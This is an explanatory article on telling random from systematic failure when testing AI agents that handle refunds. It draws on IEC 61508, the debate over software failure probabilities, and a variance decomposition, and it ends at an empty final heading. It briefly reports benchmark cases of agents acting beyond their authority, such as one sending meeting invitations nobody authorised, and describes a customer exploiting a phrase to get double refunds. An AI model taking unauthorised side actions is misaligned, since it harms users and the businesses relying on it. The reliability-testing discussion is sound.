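# Telling random from systematic failure when testing whether an AI agent does routine tasks reliably

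## Random and systematic failure in reliability engineering

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up an order, reading the returns policy and issuing a payment. Companies give agents routine work, and somebody has to judge beforehand how often an agent will get that work wrong. The usual evidence is the share of test tasks on which the agent failed. But two quite different agents can have the same failure rate. One might fail now and then on any task, while the other handles nearly everything correctly but fails every time in a few particular circumstances.

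Reliability engineers, who study how often and why equipment fails, have long drawn a similar distinction, between random and systematic failure. Their terms do not fit software perfectly, and engineers disagree about them even for hardware, but the disagreement is useful to anyone testing an agent.

### Faults, failures and demands

Engineers distinguish between "failure" and "fault", though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. A failure is an event, which Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines as the loss of ability to perform as required. A fault is a state. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines it as an inability to perform as required because of something internal to the item. When a pump seizes, the seizing is the failure, and the seized pump then has a fault.

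A fault can also come before a failure. A mistake in the specification or design leaves a fault in the item from the start, and years may pass before it causes a failure. All software faults are like this, since code does not wear out. A faulty line of code is wrong from the day a programmer writes it, and the failure comes when some input reaches that line. Electropedia's *failure* (2020) defines failure as a loss of ability, but a note excludes items that consist only of software, presumably because a program that mishandles an input was never able to handle it correctly. IEC 61508, the main IEC safety standard, defines failure more broadly. As *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes it, failure also includes operation "in any way other than as required". That wording suits an agent, which can run normally and still pay the wrong amount to the wrong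 customer.

Measuring how often something fails also requires a unit to count against. An emergency shutdown valve does nothing for months and then has to close, so engineers measure the probability that it fails to close when called on, expressed as failures per demand. A railway signalling system works around the clock, so they count its failures per hour. A refund agent may also be busy all day, but the natural unit is still the demand, in this case a refund request, because the agent can get a refund wrong only when it handles a request. In a test, the corresponding unit is the trial, which is one attempt by the agent at one task that the tester scores as a success or a failure.

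### The definitions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting a valve before a vessel bursts. Standards for particular industries build on it. The current edition dates from 2010. A third edition is in preparation, and voting on its first part is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, reproduces the two definitions with their notes. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware. For example, a capacitor, a small component that stores charge, ages even if it has the correct rating for its circuit. Thousands of others from the same factory also age, each at a slightly different pace because no two are quite identical. Nobody can say when a particular capacitor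 will fail, but the fraction that will fail in a year is fairly predictable. According to the notes, equipment with many components likewise fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times.

A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor can eliminate it. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a designer who chooses a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needs a 5-volt one. Every unit of the product then has the same weakness, and replacing a dead capacitor with a new 3-volt one doesn't remove it. According to the notes to the definition, maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause in place. The notes also include the property most valuable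 to a tester, which is that one can bring about a systematic failure on purpose by simulating its cause.

Spare parts and redundancy both help against random failures. Redundancy means installing two or three components to do the job of one. If one valve fails from ageing, the other probably will not fail in the same week. But if both valves have the same design error, whatever makes one fail will make the other fail too. exida's *Systematic failure*, a glossary entry from a safety consultancy, states that simple redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures.

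### Numbers for one kind, procedures for the other

The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a plant's designers assign one to each safety function according to how much risk the function must remove. The table gives the ranges for dangerous failures, with typical uses from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*.

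| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failures per hour | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Last line of defence, such as isolating an oil well |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Critical railway signalling |

A SIL 2 function has to fail less than once in 100 demands or, if it runs continuously, less than once in about 100 years. According to the introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the target for a single system can be set no lower than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, a limit meant to represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

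Systematic failures get no such number because their probability, according to the same introduction, "cannot in general be quantified". Engineers can estimate how fast capacitors age much better than they can estimate how many mistakes a design team has made without noticing. The standard therefore regulates how the work is done. It lists techniques for specification, design, testing and management, and requires more of them, or more rigour in applying them, as the level rises. A component that has passed this process receives a grade for systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, gives the example of a temperature sensor with SC 2. The grade expresses confidence that the sensor's measuring function is sound enough, as regards systematic failure, for use at SIL 2, but it applies only if the user installs, operates and maintains the sensor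 according to its safety manual.

For the final validation of a system, ordinary functional testing is "highly recommended" at all four levels. Statistical testing has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and a weaker one at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Expanded functional testing is highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards, and Reeve describes a less and a more rigorous version of it. The less rigorous version checks that the safety functions still work under steady inputs that a faulty process might produce. The more rigorous version adds unusual changes of input, including ones that may be very rare. This is close to what a tester has to do to find the unusual circumstances in which an AI agent fails.

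In this scheme, a designer who uses redundant components that are sufficiently independent may claim one grade more for the combination than for its weakest component. Two SC 2 sensors can therefore make an SC 3 subsystem, but using ten would not raise the grade any further.

A manufacturer that meets all the requirements may state that the safety function achieves its numerical target, even though nobody has measured or calculated the contribution from systematic failures. The claim's credibility depends on whether the listed techniques prevent mistakes. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, thinks the general idea is "sort of right", since using careful methods gives more reason to trust a program than not using them, but he calls the handling "check-boxy". An assessor asks only whether the developers used formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying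 and checking a program), not how they used them or what they used them to show.

The standard recognises only random hardware failures and systematic failures. A program has no hardware to degrade, so every software failure is systematic by definition. This makes sense for conventional programs, because one that fails on a certain input will fail on that input every time. Whether statistical methods still apply to such failures is a separate argument. The third edition will cover AI in more detail. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I AI software, includes class II subject to the additional requirements of another specification, and mentions class III only in connection with the hardware that runs it. A refund agent is not a safety function, so a shop that uses one does not have to follow the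 standard, but it can still use the distinction between random and systematic failure.

### Where engineers draw the line

The borrowed distinction is not sharp. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objects that a few stray photons can flip a bit in a computer's memory, which is clearly random but hardly degradation. Ladkin stresses that "random" in the standard means that the equipment breaks, and does not have its statistical meaning.

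The article from Analog Devices asks whether any failure is random if one looks hard enough. Analysis of a chip that died "at random" may show that a slightly wider metal track would have saved it. Widening the track is a design change, which suggests the failure may have been systematic. The author considers several definitions, including that random failures are simply those one cannot reproduce, but settles on none. He ends by suggesting that the argument may be a bit academic because the standard has measures against both kinds of failure.

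The consultancy exida has studied hundreds of sets of field data and found that failure rates for the same type of product differed by a factor of 100 in some cases. A significant part of the explanation was that people defined random failure differently. When one valve failed because it did not suit the application, the manufacturer classed the failure as systematic and blamed bad design at the customer's site. An actuator failure was also classed as systematic because it came from a manufacturing defect. Excluding such failures lowered the random failure rate and made the products look more reliable. exida's own policy is to count every real failure. Testers of AI agents face the same temptation to exclude failures, because a failed task nearly always has some peculiarity, such as a badly worded request or a slow database. A tester who discards every such case will report a high success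 rate that is useless as a measure of reliability.

Schäbe (2025) observes in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that systematic failures also occur at random times. A device that cannot withstand cold, although its specification says it should, fails on the first sufficiently cold day, and when that day comes depends on the weather. The failure is deterministic only in the sense that it has a definite cause. To someone who logs the failures but not the temperature, it looks exactly like a random failure.

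An agent built on a language model blurs the IEC's line further, because such a model commonly chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail minutes later. Since nothing has degraded, this failure would count as systematic under the standard, as every other software error does. That would put chance failures and repeatable ones, the two cases the tester most wants to separate, in the same category. Another IEC definition, Electropedia's entry for *systematic failure* (2015), works better here. It covers a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions" of handling, storage or use, so the classification depends on the pattern of failures and not on whether hardware has aged.

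For agents, a condition is anything about the task, input, tools or surroundings that can differ between trials, such as the wording of a request, the format of a date or the load on a server. A random failure occurs in some trials but not others, even though their recorded conditions are the same. A systematic failure occurs under particular conditions, either every time or far more often than under others. If an agent fails whenever the server is busy but nobody records the load, its failures will look random, just as the cold-weather failures did.

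### Two agents that handle refunds

Suppose an online shop is choosing between two agents, A and B, to handle refunds. The requests come in 100 equally frequent types, such as an unopened item returned in time, a parcel that never arrived, or an order paid partly by voucher. Agent A fails at random with probability 0.05 on each request, whatever its type. Agent B always fails on 5 of the types and never on the other 95. Both agents therefore fail on 5% of requests overall, so the average failure rate gives the shop no reason to prefer either one.

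The difference between A and B matters to the operator who has to rely on the agent. When A botches a refund and somebody notices, the simplest remedy is to let A try again, and the second attempt will very probably succeed. Retrying doesn't help with B, which will botch the same refund every time, just as a second 3-volt capacitor fails like the first. But once the operator knows the five types of request that B gets wrong, staff can handle those and leave B the rest, on which it makes no mistakes. Alternatively, a developer can find out what the five types have in common and correct an instruction or a tool, which may fix the problem permanently. A's failures aren't confined to particular types of request, so the operator has to check all of its work or find a way to make it more reliable overall.

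Customers would notice the difference too. A's errors can affect anyone, and a customer who gets a wrong refund once will most likely get a correct one the next time, while B's errors affect the same people repeatedly. If voucher orders are one of the five types, nobody who pays by voucher ever gets a correct refund, and the shop may also have a legal problem.

A tester can find A's weakness by repeating any type of task often enough. With B, the tester can repeat one of the 95 good types a thousand times without seeing an error and learn nothing about the other five. The failure appears only when the tester tries one of those five, and then a single trial is enough.

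The two agents' failure rates also respond differently to a change of shop. If A moves to another shop where the same 100 types of request occur in different proportions, it will still fail on about 5% of requests. B might never fail there if the new shop gets none of the five types, or it might fail on most requests if the shop sells mainly to people who pay by voucher.

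## What a failure probability means for software and for an AI agent

Agents A and B both fail on 5% of requests. For A the number is easy to interpret, because each refund is like a toss of a biased coin. The type of request determines whether B fails, so it isn't obvious what a 5% probability of failure could mean for B. Ordinary software resembles B, and engineers have argued for decades about whether it can have a failure probability. Their standards still differ on this. IEC 61508 has an annex on evaluating existing software statistically, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that DO-178C's stated reason is that such methods did not produce results anyone could be confident in.

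### Where chance comes in

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), presented at a safety conference in 2016, makes the case for a failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood wanted to replace the annex in IEC 61508, partly because developers were taking numbers from its tables without checking whether the mathematics applied to their software.

They accept that a program that fails on an input will always fail on it, and they represent this with a function that equals 1 for every input the program handles correctly and 0 for every other input. The function involves no chance, and it changes only if someone changes the program.

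The randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody knows in advance which inputs a program will receive or in what order, so nobody knows when it will next fail. But people can often find out how frequently each input occurs. The probability that the program fails on an input picked at random according to those frequencies is the combined frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong. B gets five types of request wrong, and each makes up 1% of requests, so its failure probability is 5%. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list post defending the paper, Littlewood (2015) writes that he first used this argument thirty years earlier. He says the main uncertainty comes from the software's interaction with the outside world.

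Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, compares a program's history to an urn full of balls. Each ball represents one run of the program and has that run's input written on it. The ball is white if the program handled the input correctly and black if it did not. Each ball's colour is fixed, but the colour of the next ball drawn is still a matter of chance. B's urn would have one black ball for every nineteen white ones.

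Ladkin and Littlewood need more assumptions to get from a single draw to a long period of use. The outcome of each demand must depend only on the current input, the demands must be independent of one another, and the failure probability must stay constant. The successes and failures then form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, like repeated tosses of the same coin. If the failure probability is p, the first failure comes on demand number k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. On average it comes on demand number 1/p, which is the 20th demand if p is 5%.

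They also require that somebody detects every failure and raises no false alarms. Ladkin illustrates this with a blind person who draws balls from an urn and guesses their colours at random. Even if every ball is white, about half of the reports will be "black". The reports form a Bernoulli process, but it describes the guesser rather than the urn. Similarly, if a scorer is careless, the failures recorded in a test of an AI agent can reflect the scorer's mistakes rather than the agent's.

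If all these assumptions hold, A and B produce records with exactly the same statistics. Suppose requests of all types arrive in random order and the shop logs only whether each refund was right. Then the shop can't tell from its log, however long, which of the two agents it is using. The Bernoulli model gives the right average for both, but to tell them apart, the shop must also record the type of each request.

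### Objections to a failure probability for software

In the 2015 mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor objected to the statement that running software is a random process. He denied that any chance was involved, and added that Littlewood had conceded the point by saying that software fails systematically. But "systematically" here means only that a given input either always or never makes the software fail. Littlewood's probability is about which input the software receives.

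Daniels and Tudor's later article is more specific. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, at least if somebody can tell which, but they dispute that the probability of success is the same on every run.

Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't hold a number above 65,535, so on the next run it returns to zero and the program produces the wrong output. The program is certain to succeed on its first 65,535 runs and fail on the next. A tester who stopped just before that run would have seen no failures. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a known starting state. If each run starts with whatever the previous one left in memory, the runs depend on each other and nobody should treat them as Bernoulli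 trials. Programmers who want a predictable calculation reset the memory first.

This doesn't rule out all software that remembers things. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a controller that stores a series of temperature readings to detect a rapid rise. An engineer can treat the whole series between two resets as one input, so nothing carries over to the next trial. But when they apply the same rule to an operating system with around 100 million logged hours without a failure, everything between start-up and shutdown counts as one input, and such a long sequence is very unlikely to recur. They can't see how anyone could validly use those hours to predict failures in a new application.

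The argument therefore still holds when a system stores state, but the state determines what a tester may count as a trial. For a refund agent, the state could include earlier messages from the same customer or the contents of the order database. If the agent refunds an order in one trial and nobody restores the database, the next trial is a different task, because the customer has already received the refund.

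Daniels and Tudor also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program and that a record of past dates supports no useful conclusion about future ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, call it a textbook mistake to infer future reliability from such a record, because the assessor should have sampled from all the dates on which the software would be used.

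These replies are correct, but the assessor first has to know that the date matters. Daniels and Tudor's more serious point is that it is very difficult to identify everything in the environment that a program depends on, and their opponents provide some of the best evidence for this. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software had been deliberately designed not to depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Ladkin describes a similar experiment on a ship in the North Sea, where the radar stopped working although its manufacturer said that it did not use GPS. One small component turned out to rely on GPS-timed signals. Ladkin accepts that unrecognised inputs are a practical problem that every statistical evaluation has to address.

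The leap-year case also shows that an average failure rate can be right while the Bernoulli model is wrong. 29 February comes once every 1,461 days, so if requests arrive evenly, failing on every request that day adds only about 0.07 percentage points to a program's long-run failure rate. But all those failures come within 24 hours, so they are far from independent.

Another of their examples is Ariane 5, a rocket that used software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, and was lost because flight conditions had changed. Ladkin and Littlewood would not dispute the lesson, since they insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, "Not merely similar; but identical." They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when maintainers enter a special combination of inputs to start its debug mode. If that combination occasionally turns up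 in a new customer's data, the software will fail there, even though its record elsewhere is perfect.

For a refund agent, "identical" is stricter than necessary. If 0.1% of requests in the new setting contain the trigger and the rest keep their old proportions, the failure probability can rise by at most 0.001. A rise of that size would invalidate a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands, but it would hardly matter for an agent that fails on 5% of them.

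Daniels and Tudor's argument about clustered defects is weaker. They cite an analysis of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no defects. Ladkin doesn't see what this has to do with the Bernoulli model, and he is right as far as the failure probability is concerned, because a defect contributes to that probability only as often as inputs reach it. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, describes Adams's study of large IBM systems, where more than 60% of the faults each showed up only once every 5,000 years on average. Hatton reports from the same study that around 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures. You therefore can't tell much about how often a program will fail from how many defects it has or which components contain them. Daniels and Tudor themselves distinguish defect density from failure rate. Clustering is more useful to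 a tester who has found one failure and is deciding where to look for others.

Programs can also have hidden modes. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that started after an elaborate series of keystrokes. If users hit the keystrokes by chance, Ladkin counts the resulting failures towards the failure probability like any others. He concedes that modelling becomes difficult if the trigger does not occur at random. Daniels and Tudor mention that a malicious person can plant a feature that stays inactive for years until the right conditions arise.

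The argument fails when someone deliberately exploits a weakness. Suppose a customer discovers that a certain phrase makes a refund agent pay twice. That customer will use the phrase again and may tell others, so its frequency in last month's requests doesn't predict its frequency next month. Without stable frequencies, we can't calculate a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor's other examples only restrict the claim to trials that start from a known state, under a mix of conditions that matches future use.

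The two sides also agree more than their language suggests. Littlewood writes that Bernoulli models are "clearly not applicable to all systems", and Daniels and Tudor accept that assuming a constant probability might be justified for a simple safety interlock with no memory. Littlewood and Strigini find this assumption reasonable for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, because a year may pass between demands. The main protection system at the British reactor Sizewell B was allowed no more than one failure per 1,000 demands, and they report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

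Instead of statistics, Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods backed up by testing, and they point to nearly 30 years of good experience with the aviation standard. Littlewood and Strigini remark that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument. Testers of a language-model agent can't use formal methods at present, because nobody knows how to write a formal specification of the right response to every possible customer, let alone prove that a large language model will meet it.

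### When the same request can succeed or fail

In Ladkin's urn, every ball is either black or white. An agent's result on the same request can vary, so its balls would have to be able to change colour between draws. Ladkin briefly considers programs with a nondeterministic step. One could follow each possible result of that step and give each branch its own probability, but the number of branches grows very quickly with the number of such steps. A language model usually has one at every word or part of a word, which makes tracing the branches impractical. A tester can instead count how often the agent fails under given conditions.

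Let x stand for the conditions that the tester records, such as the type of request and the language in which the customer wrote it. The conditional failure probability, p(x), is the probability that the agent fails when the conditions are x. The operational profile, q(x), is how often those conditions occur in actual use. The overall failure probability is the average of p(x), weighted by how common each set of conditions is:

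p = Σ q(x) p(x)

Ladkin and Littlewood's deterministic program is the special case in which x is the complete input and p(x) is always 0 or 1. Someone testing a refund agent can't use the complete input, because hardly any two customers write the same message. They have to group requests by a few recorded conditions, so p(x) averages over the differences within each group.

Variance makes it possible to say how much of an agent's unreliability is random and how much is systematic. Score each trial 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. The average score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). For an agent that fails on 5% of requests, this comes to 0.0475. It splits into two terms:

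p(1 − p) = E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + Var[p(x)]

E and Var are the mean and variance over conditions, weighted by q(x). The random term, E[p(x)(1 − p(x))], measures how much outcomes vary between trials with the same recorded conditions. The systematic term, Var[p(x)], measures how much the failure probability varies between sets of conditions. The random term equals p − E[p(x)²] and the systematic term equals E[p(x)²] − p², so they add up to p − p².

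A and B have the same total variance, 0.0475, but it is all random for A and all systematic for B. For A, p(x) is 0.05 for every type of request, so the random term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The systematic term is 0 because the types don't differ. For B, p(x) is 1 for five types and 0 for the rest, so p(x)(1 − p(x)) is 0 for every type and the random term is 0. The systematic term is the average of p(x)², which is 0.05, minus 0.05², or 0.0475.

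If attempts under the same conditions are independent, E[p(x)²] is the probability that the agent fails twice in a row on the same request, which is 0.0025 for A and 0.05 for B. If the operator notices every failure, a single retry would therefore cut A's failures from one request in 20 to one in 400. A tester can estimate E[p(x)²], and with it the two terms, by running the same tasks repeatedly.

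### Conditions that nobody recorded

A third agent, C, needs the shop's ledger service to issue a refund. It fails whenever the ledger is under maintenance, which is 5% of the time, and never otherwise. Maintenance affects all types of request equally, so a tester who records only the type will find that C fails on about 5% of requests of each type. The random term is 0.0475 and the systematic term is 0, the same as for A.

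The tester then adds the maintenance schedule to the log, so x now includes whether the ledger was available, and p(x) is 1 during maintenance and 0 otherwise. The random term falls to 0 and the systematic term rises to 0.0475, as for B. The agent hasn't changed, so the split depends on what the tester has recorded as well as on how the agent behaves.

Recording an extra condition can move variance from the random term to the systematic term, but never the other way. Splitting a group of trials into subgroups with different failure probabilities leaves the average of p(x) unchanged but raises the average of p(x)². If the subgroups have the same failure probability, neither average changes. So the systematic term calculated from a given set of records is a minimum, and more detailed records could raise it.

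One could go to the extreme of recording the random numbers that the language model used to choose its words. If nothing else varied, every failure would then be systematic, and the agent would be an ordinary deterministic program. The operator would gain very little, because nobody can tell in advance which random numbers will lead to a wrong refund. Maintenance, by contrast, is useful to record because the operator knows when it will happen and can hold requests until the ledger is back.

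C also behaves differently from A when someone retries a failed refund. With C, a retry a minute later will probably fail too, but a retry the next day will probably succeed. A tester who runs all the trials within an hour is likely to see either no failures or only failures, because the trials share the same ledger state and so are not independent.

Hidden conditions like this have misled engineers before. Soon after the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed in 1997 and started collecting data, it began to reset itself at seemingly unpredictable times. According to NIST (2010), the American standards institute, the engineers found that it reset only when it was collecting a particular type of data and its medium-priority tasks exceeded a certain load. Someone who recorded only the type of data would have seen that resets happened only with that type, but couldn't have explained why they happened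 on some occasions and not others.

### A task that fails 40% of the time

Most real agents will fall somewhere between A and B. Suppose an agent fails on 40% of orders paid partly by voucher and on very few others. These failures are systematic, but chance may still determine whether the agent fails on a particular voucher order. There is therefore no point in classifying a single failure as random or systematic. The variance formula divides up the variation across a whole set of trials.

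Suppose agent D fails 40% of the time on 10 of the shop's 100 types of request, 10% of the time on another 10, and never on the remaining 80. Its overall failure rate is again 5%. The average of p(x)² is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.017, which gives the values in the table. The last column assumes that the operator notices every failure and that repeated attempts are independent once the type of request is known.

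| Agent | Random term | Systematic term | Failure rate after one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.25% |
| B | 0 | 0.0475 | 5% |
| D | 0.033 | 0.0145 | 1.7% |

Just 10 request types account for 80% of D's failures, even though its random term is more than twice its systematic term. If staff took over those 10 types, D would fail on only about 1.1% of the requests it still handled. The two terms are a useful summary, but an operator deciding which requests to give the agent needs to look at p(x) for each type.

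A 40% failure rate on voucher orders could also have different causes. The agent may find every voucher order equally difficult and get each one wrong four times in ten. Or 40% of the orders may involve an expired voucher, which the agent always mishandles, while it gets all the others right. A tester can separate these cases by running individual orders many times. If expired vouchers are the cause, each order will either always fail or always succeed. Retrying will not help, but checking the expiry date will show which orders to send to staff. If every order is equally difficult, two retries would reduce the failure rate from 40% to 6.4%, provided that the attempts are independent. Even repeated attempts at an identical order may not be independent, because something like the load on the server could decide the outcome and stay the same for an hour. Before attributing such failures to chance,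 the tester should run the same order at different times and record the load.

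## Stating the reliability claim before testing

No test result can contradict the statement that an agent "is reliable at refunds". If the agent gets 30 refunds wrong, its developer can say that the requests were unusual, that the errors were small, or that last week's update fixed them. The shop can rule out such answers only by settling several questions before the first trial, and how it settles most of them will affect the failure rate it measures.

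### What counts as a trial and as a failure

For a refund agent, a sensible trial is one request, from the customer's first message until the agent closes the case. The tester restores the order database before each trial. A retry after an error message belongs to the same trial, because the customer asked for only one refund. The tester also needs a rule for runs that never finish. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that use tools to act on images from a simulated user, and stopped each run after 100 steps or when a time limit expired. The shop should count an unfinished run as a failure, since the customer still has no refund.

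Failure has to cover more than a wrong amount. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents office tasks that contain traps. In one, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting that includes people from outside the company. An agent that moves the meeting but also sends those people new invitations has done something nobody authorised. Ma and colleagues pass a run only if the agent completed the main action, got the details right, used its tools validly, caused no side effects and reported accurate information. Claude 4.5 Opus failed this stricter standard in 48% of the runs where it left the database at least roughly as it should be (a match of 0.8 or more out of 1).

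Some failures are also much worse than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves severity out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and otherwise behaves safely would still have a good average. The shop can likewise set a separate limit for severe failures, such as paying the wrong person or paying twice.

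### The exact system and its conditions

An agent's success rate depends on more than which model it uses. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 29.1% of tasks with its reasoning mode off and 41.5% with it set to high. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-5's success rate on a set of airline tasks from 45.3% to 62.6% without changing the model, by reminding it of the rules, asking the customer for confirmation before any action that changed a record, and trimming the conversation history. The claim should therefore list the dated model version, its settings, the prompt, the returns policy, the tools and the permissions. Changing any of these creates a new system, which needs its own test.

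The shop may exclude only conditions that somebody can recognise before the agent acts, such as voucher orders and ledger maintenance. "Confusing requests" do not qualify, because nobody can identify them in advance, and afterwards every request the agent failed on would seem confusing.

For the conditions that remain, the tester needs the operational profile, q(x). John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the best-known way to build one in 1993. His method divides use by customer group, then by kind of user within each group, system mode, function and individual operation. At each level the tester estimates each branch's share of use, from logs where they exist, and then multiplies the shares along each path. If 80% of refund requests come through web chat, 25% of those concern late parcels and 5% of those late-parcel requests involve a voucher, then late parcels with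 a voucher on web chat make up 1% of refund requests.

Suppose the shop's log for the past year contains 30,000 requests. Each of the 100 equally frequent types will appear about 300 times, give or take 35, which is precise enough for estimating an average. But if the tester also records four languages and three levels of server load, there are 1,200 combinations, with an average of only 25 requests each. The tester can treat some conditions as independent and multiply their shares to estimate how common a combination is, but other conditions are correlated. For example, heavy load and requests about unwanted presents both become more common after Christmas.

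A real log will also miss some rare types of request. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple estimate of the share of future requests that will be of these missing types: divide the number of types seen exactly once by the number of requests in the log. If 60 types appear once each among the 30,000 requests, the estimate is about 0.2%. That matters a great deal for a claim that the agent fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests, though hardly at all if the claim is fewer than 2%.

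The log records requests that customers sent to human staff. Customers may write differently to an agent, so the tester should compare the profile with requests from the first weeks of actual use.

### The target, the confidence level and the stopping rule

The shop can work out a target failure rate from its refund volume and costs. Say a refund costs £4 if staff handle it and 50p if the agent does, and a failed one costs £50 to put right. The agent saves £3.50 per refund, so it breaks even if it fails on 3.50/50, or 7%, of requests. Agents A and B fail on 5%, so they still save money, although correcting their failures uses up £2.50 of every £3.50 saved. Staff time sets a tighter limit. If the shop handles 2,500 refunds a month and its staff can correct only 50, the agent can fail on at most 2%.

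Severe failures need a different calculation. If the owner will tolerate three a year among 30,000 refunds, the limit is one in 10,000, and showing that the agent meets it would take about 30,000 trials without a severe failure. Sizewell B had a similar problem. According to Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, its original target was also one failure in 10,000 demands, but people doubted that anyone could demonstrate it. An analysis of the whole reactor's safety case then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. The shop can likewise relax its target to one in 1,000 if its payment system independently blocks nine out of ten severe errors. The shop should check that the payment system doesn't miss the same cases that the agent gets wrong.

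At a 95% confidence level, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate will be below the true rate in at most 5% of uses. If the shop sets one such bound for all failures and another for severe ones, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 10%. If wrongly accepting an agent would be very expensive, the shop should ask for 99% confidence.

The stopping rule fixes in advance the number of trials or how that number will be decided. An agent that fails on 5% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing 59 trials in a row. If the tester blames each failed batch on a technical problem and starts again, the chance of getting a perfect batch within ten attempts rises to 39%.

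The same rule should cover trials that the tester may declare void, for instance because a simulated customer misbehaved. Ma and colleagues recalculated their results without such trials. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the weakest agents tended to lose the most trials, so discarding them did not affect all agents equally. Someone who doesn't know whether the agent succeeded should decide which trials are void.

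### The claim in full

With these choices made, the shop can write its claim:

> The claim concerns release 7 of the refund agent, which uses the model version dated 14 September 2026, default settings, the prompt and returns policy of 1 October 2026, and tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing to customers. It can refund at most £200 per order. It handles requests in English, in the mix found in the shop's log for October 2025 to September 2026. Staff handle voucher orders and requests in other languages, and the shop holds requests while the ledger is under maintenance. A trial is one request, starting from a restored database. The agent fails if, when it closes the case or after 30 minutes, the customer does not have the outcome the policy requires, or if the agent has done anything the policy does not permit. The failure is severe if the agent pays the wrong person, pays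 twice, overpays by more than £50 or reveals another customer's data. The claim is that the agent fails on fewer than 2% of requests and fails severely on fewer than 0.1%. The tester will pick 3,000 requests at random from the log, run each once and stop. The shop will accept the claim if the 95% upper confidence bounds on both rates are below these limits.

Trials can now refute the claim. If 150 of the 3,000 fail, the agent's failure rate is clearly above 2%. If 55 fail, the observed rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is above 2%, so the shop can't tell whether the agent meets the target. One severe failure would leave the same doubt about the 0.1% limit, because 3,000 trials are just enough to support that limit when none of them fails severely. In either inconclusive case, the shop doesn't deploy the agent on this evidence.

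### Average, every condition, most contexts

The model claim is about an average, Σ q(x)p(x), so an agent like B with only one bad type out of 100 would meet the 2% target. People easily read more into the claim than this.

To protect customers with that type of request, the shop would have to claim that p(x) is below 2% for every type on its list. If this much stronger claim is true, the average failure rate will also be below 2% in any other shop that receives only the listed types, provided the agent fails on each type as often there, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. But if no trials fail, the tester needs only 149 to support an average below 2%, while the stronger claim needs 149 for each type, or 14,900 for 100 types.

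A vendor may want to make a different claim, such as that the agent fails on fewer than 2% of requests in at least 90% of shops like this one. Testing that claim requires sampling many shops, because even a million trials in one shop are evidence about only that shop. Pooling the trials from all the shops doesn't solve this either. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of requests in 5 of 50 equally busy shops and never fails in the other 45. The pooled failure rate is 1% and the vendor's claim is true, but neither reveals the 10% failure rate in those 5 shops.

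### Errors in the answer key

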